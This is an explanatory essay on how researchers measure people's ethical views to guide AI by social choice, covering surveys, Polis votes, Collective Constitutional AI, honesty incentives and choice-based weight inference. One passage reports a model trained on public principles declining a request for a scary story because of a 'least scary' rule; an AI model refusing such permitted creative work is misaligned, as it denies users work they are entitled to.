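# Measuring what people think is right for AI guided by social choice

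## What it means to measure an ethical view

Social choice derives one group decision or ranking from the views of many individuals. Elections do this with votes and, more loosely, markets do it with purchases. Some AI ethics researchers have proposed that an AI system should act on the combined ethical views of a large group of people, perhaps everyone, instead of following a moral theory that its designers picked. An ethical view is what a person thinks is right or ought to be done, as distinct from what they would like for themselves. Someone has to measure each person's view before the views can be combined, and different methods can give different results for the same person.

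Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds this structure in two older proposals. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they were as smart as the AI. The other is "bottom-up" ethics, in which a system learns its ethics from the people it deals with, roughly as children do. Developers of language models already use a more mundane version. They commonly show human annotators two responses, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind that annotators prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree about what is desirable, this training becomes a way of combining conflicting judgments. The standard method nevertheless treats the disagreement as noise around a single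 shared truth.

### Why a designer would want people's views

Baum finds three reasons in the literature for guiding AI by social choice. The first is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the programmers of a powerful system have no special claim to decide for everyone else. The second is that designers may not want to impose their own ethics, or to think about ethics at all, and asking the public seems to let them avoid this. The third is the hope that a crowd is wiser than its members because combining many views evens out individual errors.

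Baum criticizes the last two. Calling a view "wiser" requires a standard. If the standard is the crowd's own combined view, the argument is circular, and if it comes from anywhere else, someone has already chosen an ethics. Reluctant designers who consult the public still have to decide whom to consult and how, and those decisions shape the result. Kevin Baum (a different author) and Slavkovik (2025) similarly conclude in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often somewhere obscure, rather than removing them.

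The reason for consulting people also affects how their views should be measured. If the aim is fairness, the view that goes into the system has to be recognisably the person's own, so a method fails if it produces a view she would disown, however admirable that view is. If the aim is wisdom, a method may reasonably discard her careless answers or correct her factual mistakes. This difference helps explain much of the disagreement about methods.

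### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum describes three decisions that anyone building an AI guided by social choice must make. Standing is whose views count, measurement is how to identify each person's view, and aggregation is how to combine the views into one. For example, a self-driving car that learns its speed from its occupants gives standing to them but not to people outside who breathe its exhaust. It measures the occupants' views by observing how they use the controls, and it might aggregate those views by averaging their settings.

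Baum thinks designers cannot leave these questions to the AI, because any process for settling them already contains an answer to them. His example is that women in the United States and elsewhere gained the vote when men voted for it. The same is true of measurement, since an AI that asked people how they would like it to learn their views would already need a way to interpret their replies.

A more practical reason to settle how to measure views before combining them is that the combining can use only the information collected. Suppose three people, X, Y and Z, rank three options. X ranks them A, B, C. Y ranks them B, C, A. Z ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century theorist who described it. Baum notes a possible solution: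 if X and Y only slightly prefer B to C, while Z strongly prefers C, then C may be the best choice. But rankings alone don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, so this solution is available only if people were also asked about that when their views were collected.

Asking how strongly people hold an ethical view may not give a usable answer, because some people have protected values, which they refuse to trade for any amount of another value. Baum imagines one person who would categorically forbid excessive pollution and another who would categorically forbid any restriction on how people drive. A scale of strength would have to record both views as infinite, in opposite directions. Capping the scale makes it possible to add the views together, but it misreports what both people think.

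### Ethical views, tastes, interests and predictions

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that each person has two sets of preferences. Subjective preferences are the ones a person actually has, which reflect their own position and attachments. Ethical preferences are the ones they have when they judge impersonally. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains that by this Harsanyi meant judging as if they had an equal chance of being put in the place of anyone in the society, with that individual's tastes and attitudes as well as their income.

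A person's subjective and ethical preferences can differ. Suppose that in a society of ten, policy P gives you 100 units of well-being and everyone else 10, while policy Q gives all ten people 30. If you care mainly about yourself, you subjectively prefer P. But with an equal chance of being anyone, you could expect (100 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 19 units under P and 30 under Q, so your ethical preference is for Q. You can consistently hold both preferences, just as a rich person can disapprove of the inequality that made them rich and still like being rich.

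Harsanyi's definition, however, relies on a good deal of theory. Mongin points out that it moves from impartiality to ignorance of who you are, and then from ignorance to equal odds of being anyone, and that neither step is logically necessary. Someone who thinks parents ought to put their own children first has an ethical view in the ordinary sense, but under Harsanyi's definition it would count only if it passed the impersonal test. That seems too narrow for a researcher who wants to learn what people think is right. The useful part of Harsanyi's distinction is that one person can have two orderings, and a question meant to measure one may measure the other instead.

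Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made this point against his fellow economists. In a passage excerpted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he objected that they gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to cover the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices all at once. Sen separated two ways of caring about others. If knowing about the torture of other people makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it leaves you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Because of commitment, what people choose may not be what is good for them. Commitment also makes ethical views hard to infer from conduct, since two people at the same protest may be there for different reasons. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment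 differ in the reason for acting, not in how much better off the person expects to feel. Sen held that evidence of commitment must draw on sources besides observed choices, "including introspection and discussion".

Tastes cause similar confusion. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. They prefer the lamb but may order the vegetables anyway. Inferring their tastes from their orders would then be a mistake, and asking which dish they enjoy would miss the principle they are acting on.

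### The car buyers

The best-known example comes from self-driving cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median was 85. When asked how they expected manufacturers to program cars, they gave a median of 70. The second figure is a prediction, so an AI that treated it as an ethical view would give less weight to minimising casualties than these people thought it should.

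The gap between ethics and self-interest was much wider. In another of the surveys, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member beside them. They rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale even when a family member was in the car. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make the sacrifice was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. Another group divided 100 points among different algorithms. The car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have, and 33 as a car to buy.

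The purchase figures in these surveys are answers to hypothetical questions, as the moral ratings are, so the study shows a gap between answers to two questions, not between what people say and what they do. It also shows that "what is right?" is more than one question. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, although the same participants rated the sacrifices as highly moral. A designer who writes one rule for every car is arguably in the legislator's position, and it is not obvious which of those two answers the designer should use.

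Small changes of wording matter too. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* summarised the finding as a belief that cars should value occupants' and pedestrians' lives equally. The researchers had asked about minimising casualties, which is different because a person can want fewer deaths overall and still think a child's life should weigh more than an adult's.

### What a measurement can deliver

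The simplest way to measure an ethical view is to ask a yes-or-no question, as when 76% of respondents favoured sacrificing the passenger to save ten pedestrians. The answers are easy to collect and count, but they cover only the case in the question. When Bonnefon and colleagues varied the number of pedestrians, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one, and approval rose with the number of lives at stake.

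A ranking puts several options in order. A rating or a budget of points also records how strongly someone prefers each option, though one person's 85 may not mean the same as another's. More ambitious methods try to infer a rule, such as "sacrifice the passenger if that saves at least five people". A rule is attractive because an AI will face cases that nobody thought to ask about. Reasons provide still more information, because two people who give the same answer in this case may disagree in the next. One might spare the pedestrians because there are more of them, and the other because the pedestrians never agreed to the risk of riding in the car.

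Language model developers could collect most of these things. Halpern and colleagues list demonstrations, ratings, critiques and comments in ordinary language among the possible kinds of feedback. In practice, the standard method relies on comparisons between two responses, and many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so they record a 51–49 split the same way as a unanimous verdict.

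A measurement can be bad in two ways, and the first is to be unreliable. A method is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated on the same person. Suppose a researcher asks a hundred people the passenger-or-pedestrians question, half of whom say yes, and asks them again two weeks later. If 95 of them give the same answer, the question is fairly reliable. If 55 do, it is barely better than tossing a coin for each person.

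Validity is the degree to which a method measures what it is meant to measure. If the researcher instead asked, "Would you buy this car?", and each person gave the same answer both times, the method would be perfectly reliable but still a poor measure of ethical views, because many people who think the car is right do not want to own it. Validity is harder to check than reliability because researchers cannot test a questionnaire against a known ethical view the way a shopkeeper can test a scale with a known weight.

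### The environmentalist who drives fast

Baum gives the example of a woman who cares about the environment but also drives fast, which wastes energy. She gets a self-driving car that is meant to act on her ethics. The car will travel quickly if it learns from her driving record, and efficiently if it learns from a questionnaire about how she thinks she should drive. Both methods are technically easy, and either could arguably capture her "true" view. The choice between them has a modest effect for one car but a large one across a fleet. Baum cites tests by Mersky and Samaras in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% depending on their programming.

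More data of the same kind would not help, because she may speed every morning and tick "slower" on every form. Both methods would then be entirely reliable and still disagree, so the disagreement needs to be interpreted. Perhaps she believes she ought to slow down but fails to, in which case the questionnaire records her view correctly and her driving shows a weakness. Perhaps, as Baum suggests, she just thinks other people should drive slower. Or perhaps she ticked the box because doing so had no consequences for her, and her driving is the better guide to how much she cares.

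Researchers and philosophers have taken at least seven positions on what should count as evidence of a person's ethical view. The most direct is to ask her and accept her answer. Another is to show her pairs of concrete cases and infer her principles from her choices. Those who trust behaviour would go by what she does, because acting on a view usually takes more sacrifice than stating it. An interviewer would ask for her reasons in her own words, and what she makes of any mismatch between what she says and does. Supporters of deliberation would wait for the judgment she reaches after learning the facts and discussing the matter with other people. Idealists look for the view she would hold with full information and unlimited time to reflect. Where she has not answered, or cannot, some would accept a statistical model's prediction of her answer or a proxy's answer on her behalf.

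## Asking people directly with surveys and votes on statements

The main argument for asking people directly is that they probably know better than anyone else what they think is right. An environmentalist who drives fast may think she ought to slow down, even though her driving doesn't show it. Her speed also depends on things like how late she is for work, whereas a researcher can ask her specifically what she thinks is right. Researchers can also ask about situations that have not come up yet, such as what a chatbot should do when a user confesses to a crime. If the reason for consulting the public is fairness, asking directly also helps because people will recognise the recorded views as the ones they gave.

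Survey questions also take little work to ask, and everyone can get the same one. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a survey that measured support for 79 policies on AI and the economy and showed respondents arguments for and against. Interviewing 56,000 people for an hour each would take one interviewer about 28 years of full-time work.

### How people arrive at an answer

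In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski divide answering a survey question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Someone asked "Should a chatbot report users who admit to breaking the law?" has to understand the question, bring relevant things to mind, form a judgment from them and fit that judgment to the answers on offer. Different errors enter at each step.

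The first problem is that people can interpret the same question differently. If a question about breaking the law makes one person think of murder and another of speeding, they may give opposite answers while agreeing about every actual case, or the same answer while disagreeing. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by crowdworkers in 75 countries in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. A survey that asked "Should AI be truthful?" would probably find near-unanimous agreement and miss these differences.

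At the retrieval step, people use what comes to mind, so a recent news story can count for more than a principle they have held for years. Earlier questions can also influence what comes to mind. Someone who has just answered questions about terrorism will think of different lawbreakers from someone who has just been asked about whistleblowers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers they analysed as "top of mind" preferences because the descriptions averaged 40 words and the median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes.

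The next step is judgment. Few people already have an opinion on chatbots that report crimes, so most have to form one on the spot. They may weigh the considerations haphazardly, or stop at the first one that seems decisive.

Finally, survey results depend on which answers respondents can choose from. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent US surveys about AI. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. In Quinnipiac's, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. The positive share was nearly four times as large in the Quinnipiac survey, though the middle option may not explain the whole gap, since Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked about consequences. All five surveys leaned negative, so the direction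 of opinion seems reliable, even though the size of the lean depends heavily on the question. People who design surveys about ethics must also choose which options to list, as researchers found when they let respondents say that self-driving cars should treat everyone equally.

When people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, they can make distinctions that the survey's writers didn't anticipate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. But someone then has to interpret the answers, so part of the error comes from the reader instead of the respondent. When two people independently coded a sample of the answers for the values they expressed, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

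### A moral questionnaire

Researchers can rely less on any single wording by asking several questions about the same thing. The best-known moral questionnaire of this type is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people in all cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitive concerns. The first version, from 2011, had 30 items on five concerns, and psychologists have used it in hundreds of studies.

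The questionnaire had several faults. Half the items asked how relevant various considerations were to a person's moral thinking, and these items made the scores less consistent. People's answers about a single concern were often inconsistent with each other, especially outside Western countries. The single "fairness" score covered both equal shares and shares in proportion to merit, which sometimes conflict.

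In 2023, Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a replacement in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They wrote 116 candidate items and cut them to 50 after trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other nations and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate each item from 1, "does not describe me at all", to 5, "describes me extremely well", and the score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings.

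| Foundation | Sample item | Consistency across 19 nations |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." | 0.85–0.94 |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." | 0.85–0.95 |
| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." | 0.77–0.93 |
| Loyalty | "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." | 0.83–0.93 |
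| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." | 0.80–0.90 |
| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." | 0.73–0.87 |

The last column gives coefficient omega, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when people who agree with one item on a foundation tend to agree with the others. By convention, 0.70 is adequate, so these figures are good. They measure consistency within one sitting, not whether the same person would get the same scores next month.

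Comparing countries is harder, because the scores are comparable only if people with the same underlying concern answer the items the same way wherever they live. Atari and colleagues tested this by estimating, for each item, how readily people in each country endorse it at a given level of concern. They accepted a foundation if no more than 25% of these estimates were out of line with the rest. Care, equality, proportionality and authority passed comfortably, and loyalty passed narrowly, at 24.6%. Purity failed, at 39.5%, and its most problematic item was about treating the human body like a temple. So if one country averages higher on purity than another, people there may care more about purity or may just read the items differently, and a worldwide average would mix the two.

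Even if scores were perfectly comparable, an AI designer could not always infer from them what a person thinks is right in a particular case. For example, someone can score 5 on both equality and proportionality, which had a weak positive correlation (0.21 on average across the 19 nations). Those scores would not show how this person thinks a company should divide a bonus between a fast worker and a slow one. Some items also may not measure ethical views. Several are about feelings, such as being pained when someone ignores another person's needs. Atari and colleagues included such items deliberately, because the theory treats moral judgment as quick and intuitive. But a person who helps others out of duty rather than feeling might score low on care, although she thinks helping is required.

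### Votes on short statements

In a questionnaire, the researchers choose the topics. Polis, an online platform, lets participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to collect principles for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe theirs was the first language model trained on principles from the public.

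The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because people without it had provided poor data in a pilot. Voting began with 21 statements the researchers had chosen, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's existing principles. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

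The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, reasoning that the model had no way to report anything. This makes sense if the aim is to produce usable training principles, but it leaves a less complete record of people's ethical views, since whoever wrote the statement presumably meant it.

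To choose among the statements that remained, Huang and colleagues used software that sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns. It found two groups. They gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the shares are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.19, so a large group cannot give a statement a high score when a small group rejects it. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, although the person may just be unsure.

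The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own list of principles, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number of ideas. This produced a cutoff of 0.723, which nobody had chosen as the right level of agreement. If Anthropic's list had been longer, the public list would have included less popular views.

They also merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing two responses, because the training method, Constitutional AI, requires that format. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the new wording may ask for more than people wanted, since someone can want an AI never to be rude without wanting it to be as respectful as possible in every reply. Another of the 75 final principles is to choose the response that is "least scary".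 When Huang and colleagues asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's principles wrote one. People who voted against scary AI may well have meant AI that is itself threatening, and had no objection to it writing scary stories.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well at language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees this as pointing towards more democratic ways of training AI. The result is encouraging on the practical side, but a model can score well on a bias test whether or not its principles match what the participants thought, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their model followed the principles.

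They also found little polarisation and took this as a sign of common ground. Some of the agreement surely does reflect common ground, but people can easily agree that an AI should be honest, kind and helpful. Statements that set one value against another did worse. Neither a statement putting the common good above individual rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare won enough support across the two groups to be included. Participants had no way to record how much they cared about a statement or which principle should take priority when two conflict.

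### Public input since 2023

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries judged examples instead of principles. The company wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but participants did not have to read it. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

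The 80% figure depends partly on which language model ranked the responses. As OpenAI acknowledges, the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, and another model might have ranked them differently. Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants, which is a pity, because they had explained their rankings and were the best judges of whether a new rule captured their reasons. OpenAI had already run pilot studies of a similar size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

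Anthropic has meanwhile changed the form of its principles. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company announced an 84-page constitution, which it hopes will give its model Claude good judgment and an ethical character. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) says he helped write the constitution as an Anthropic employee. Votes could show whether the public approves of particular sentences in such a document, but would be a poor way to write one.

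*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines 119 conversations on Polis and traces how developers, organisers and participants each shape the results. Participants answer for themselves, but organisers strongly influence which statements they respond to, because they supply the first statements and moderate later ones. The software determines which statements each participant sees. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) covers several conversations from a project that gathered the views of more than 5,000 Austrians on climate policy, along with others. Across the conversations it covers, the moderation filter removes roughly half of all statements, including some that nobody voted on. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers removed about three-quarters.

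### Answering to look good and answering to win

Some people give false survey answers to look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Someone who thinks an AI doctor should treat citizens before immigrants may deny it to an interviewer, and perhaps even on an anonymous form. This bias is a particular problem for ethical questions, because one answer often makes a person sound more ethical.

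Some people seem to answer carelessly or for fun, especially on panels that anyone can join. In an opt-in poll that Roser cites, a fifth of American respondents under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew then put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, and the share fell to 3%.

People may also misreport their views to get their way. Suppose a designer plans to use the average of everyone's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If you think 60 is right and expect the others to average 80, your best answer is 0. One person has little effect on a large survey, but exaggerating takes no more effort than answering honestly, and if a whole group does it, the average can change a lot.

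In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how far this can go under a proposal for self-driving cars. The proposal describes each person's ethics as a set of weights on features of an accident, such as who dies, and then averages the weights. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so you can picture each view as an arrow and the average as another arrow pointing somewhere in between. Their model has two groups, a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group agrees.

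Suppose the majority is 70% of the population and the two groups' arrows are 60 degrees apart. If everyone is honest, the combined arrow lies 17 degrees from the majority's. The minority can pull it to 25 degrees by reporting an arrow 115 degrees from the majority's, almost twice as far away as its real view. The majority can respond by tilting its own report in the opposite direction. Neither group can gain by changing its answer once the majority reports an arrow 25 degrees to one side of its true view and the minority reports one 90 degrees to the other side of the majority's true view. The combined arrow then points exactly where the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever such an equilibrium exists, which it does unless the groups are nearly opposed and close in size.

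The car does what the majority thinks is right even though every recorded answer is false, which is an odd result for anyone trying to measure ethical views.

The model assumes that people know how big each group is and where the average is heading. Respondents to an ordinary survey rarely know either, so the result is more worrying for a well-publicised consultation with organised campaigns. Changing how the answers are combined can help. If the designer picks one person at random and applies her answers to everyone, nobody has a reason to lie, and the minority gets its way 30% of the time. But Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. Taking the median of each weight also removes an individual's incentive to lie, but in this model it always gives the majority what it wants.

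### Hiding the answer in noise

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method for asking embarrassing questions, which he called randomised response. Suppose the statement is "An AI doctor should treat citizens before immigrants". Each respondent privately spins a spinner, which lands on the statement with probability p and otherwise on its negation. She answers "yes" or "no" to whether she agrees with the version it landed on. The researcher hears her answer but never learns which version that was.

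If a share h of the population holds the view, the yes answers come from holders who got the statement and from non-holders who got the negation:

yes-share = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives:

h = (yes-share + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.7 and 46% answer yes, then h = (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.4, or 40%. The method fails at p = 0.5 because everyone is then equally likely to answer yes, whatever their true answer, and the formula divides by zero.

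The procedure estimates the share of the population that holds a view while hiding each individual's view. In the example, someone who answers yes has a 61% chance of holding the view, compared with 40% for a person picked at random, so she can plausibly deny it. The estimate is less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points instead of 1.5, and matching the direct question's precision would take more than six times as many people.

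A population share is enough for a majority vote on a single statement. It is less useful for a procedure such as group-aware consensus, which needs individual votes to sort people into groups. Randomised response also relies on people to trust the spinner and follow it. If some people say no regardless of where it lands, the estimate will be too low. The method also gives people who want to sway the result no reason to answer honestly.

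### Paying for honesty

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, tries to give people a reason to answer honestly. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. She earns points, usually worth money, if her answer is more common than people predicted, and she earns further points for the accuracy of her prediction.

Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement and the typical prediction was 25%. (Prelec uses the geometric mean of the predictions.) Each person who agreed gets a score of the natural logarithm of 0.40 / 0.25, or about 0.47. The other 60% disagreed, and the typical prediction for that answer was 75%, so each of them gets the natural logarithm of 0.60 / 0.75, or about −0.22.

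Respondents do best by answering honestly because a person's own view is evidence about other people's. Someone who agrees with the statement knows of at least one person who does, so she should estimate the share who agree a little higher than someone who disagrees would. She should also expect the average prediction to be too low, since it includes the lower guesses of people who disagree. She should therefore expect her true answer to be the surprisingly common one.

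The proof assumes a large sample in which everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed. Each person then updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, using their own opinion as the only private evidence. The proof also assumes that people care only about their score and expect others to be honest. Under these conditions honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by lying if nobody else lies, but other equilibria also exist.

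Several of these assumptions may not hold for ethical questions. Suppose a strict vegan thinks an AI should never help anyone cook meat. If everyone already knows that 3% of people share her view, it cannot be surprisingly common, and telling the truth earns her nothing extra. She may also care about more than her score. A few dollars might persuade someone to admit to an embarrassing opinion, but a person who believes that an AI's rules will lead to deaths has a good reason to give up the money and exaggerate.

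## Inferring principles from choices between concrete cases

People are often more confident about cases than about principles. Someone who has no idea how to rank honesty against kindness may still be sure that a doctor should tell a particular patient the truth. Philosophers rely on this confidence when they reject a principle because it gives the wrong answer in some example. Choices between cases can also show how people weigh one value against another. The Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic's model could support both honesty and kindness without deciding what an AI should do when the truth would hurt. If a researcher asks them to choose between a blunt, true answer and a comforting, false one, they have to give up some kindness or some honesty, and their choice is evidence of which matters more to them.

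In this approach, researchers show people pairs of concrete cases, record their choices and work out which principles best explain them. Participants never have to state the principles. This is convenient, but it means they may not recognise the inferred principles as their own.

### Turning choices into weights

The usual method comes from conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to learn how much buyers care about each feature of a product. Suppose a researcher wants to know who people think should get a donated kidney. She lists features that might matter, such as how many years of life a patient would gain and how many dependents the patient has. She then makes up pairs of patients, setting each feature at random, because if the patients with children were always younger, she couldn't tell whether people favoured parents or younger patients. Participants choose one patient from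 each pair, and a computer finds the weights on the features that make those choices most probable.

This requires a formula that connects weights to choices. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. A patient's score is the sum of their features, each multiplied by its weight. If d is the first patient's score minus the second's, then:

probability of choosing the first patient = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

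Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose one participant's weights are 0.08 for each year of life and 0.5 for each dependent. The first patient would gain ten more years than the second, but the second has one dependent and the first has none. The extra years are worth 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 and the dependent is worth 0.5, so the first patient scores 0.3 higher. The participant has a 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) chance, or 57%, of choosing the first patient. Her weights imply that she treats one dependent as equal to 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25 years of life. She may never have thought of it that way, but an algorithm could apply the figure to patients she was never asked about.

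The simple version of the formula gives a dependent the same weight whether the patient is 30 or 70. It also lets enough of one feature make up for any lack of another, which people with protected values would reject. And the 57% can be hard to interpret. For one person, it means she would choose the first patient in about 57 of 100 repetitions. If the data come from many people, it could mean that everyone is torn, or that 57% are certain of one answer and 43% are certain of the other.

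### Who should get the kidney?

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Algorithms find the swaps, and committees often decide which patients get priority. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive the priorities from the public's choices. They didn't want to program in a general moral theory, because ethicists disagree about which one is right and the theories are too vague to implement.

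Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people online to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers in favour concerned age, although the instructions had used age as an example. Health problems related to behaviour got 53, other health problems got 44, and having dependents got 18. The researchers kept only the top three, so a person who cared most about whether patients had dependents could not express this in the rest of the study. They acknowledge that people could name only what occurred to them, and that more might have endorsed some of the rarer attributes if asked directly.

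Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Participants chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer in 6% of theirs.

Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into Bradley-Terry scores, using a form of the model in which a patient's chance of being chosen is their score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores. They set the top patient's score at 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 1 / 1.236, or 81%, of the time. The researchers warn against concluding that people think saving the healthy patient is four times as important,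 because the scores reflect how consistently people prefer one patient, not how much more they value saving that patient. If two patients were identical except that one would live a day longer, nearly everyone might choose that one, and the ratio of the scores would be enormous despite the trivial difference between the patients.

The researchers used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that would save the same number of people, because participants had never compared different numbers of patients, such as two of one type against three of another. Even so, in simulations covering five years, the algorithm matched the top type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom type. When the researchers kept the order but replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, the results hardly changed. They depended almost entirely on the ranking, which is reassuring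 because the choices are much better evidence of a ranking than of exact values.

A single set of scores also hides disagreement. As *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out, an algorithm that uses these scores will always save the top-scoring patient over a young, healthy heavy drinker. The scores imply that people would choose the heavy drinker about 9% of the time. If those choices come from a minority who think drinking should not count, the algorithm never makes the choice they prefer.

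### Fourteen answers each

One solution is to fit a separate set of weights for every person. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this for 1,303,778 people who had made 18,254,285 comparisons between outcomes of self-driving car accidents on the Moral Machine website. The researchers described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of victims of each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. They then averaged everyone's weights to get a single rule for the car.

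The total is huge, but it comes to only about 14 answers per person. Fourteen answers can constrain 23 weights in at most 14 independent ways, which leaves at least nine ways to change a person's weights without affecting how well they explain her answers. If the dilemmas are varied enough, some set of weights will fit any 14 answers perfectly, even if she answered at random. Her answers may show that she usually spares the larger group, because the groups often differ in size, but they cannot show how she would weigh a doctor against a pregnant woman if few of her dilemmas included either.

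Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few. They tested their method on 20 simulated voters whose true weights on ten features they knew. The method picked the right one of five options for the group 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. These figures are for group decisions, in which individual errors partly cancel out, so the models of individual voters were probably less accurate. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in the real data to cancel out too. That is plausible for careless clicks, but averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share, such as one caused by a picture that makes some victims easier to notice.

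They describe two ways to get better individual models. One, from later work by Kim and colleagues, is to assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model starts near the average and moves away from it only as far as her answers justify. This made the predictions more accurate, but if someone with unusual views gives only 14 answers, much of the view recorded as hers will actually be other people's. This is a serious problem if the reason for consulting her was fairness.

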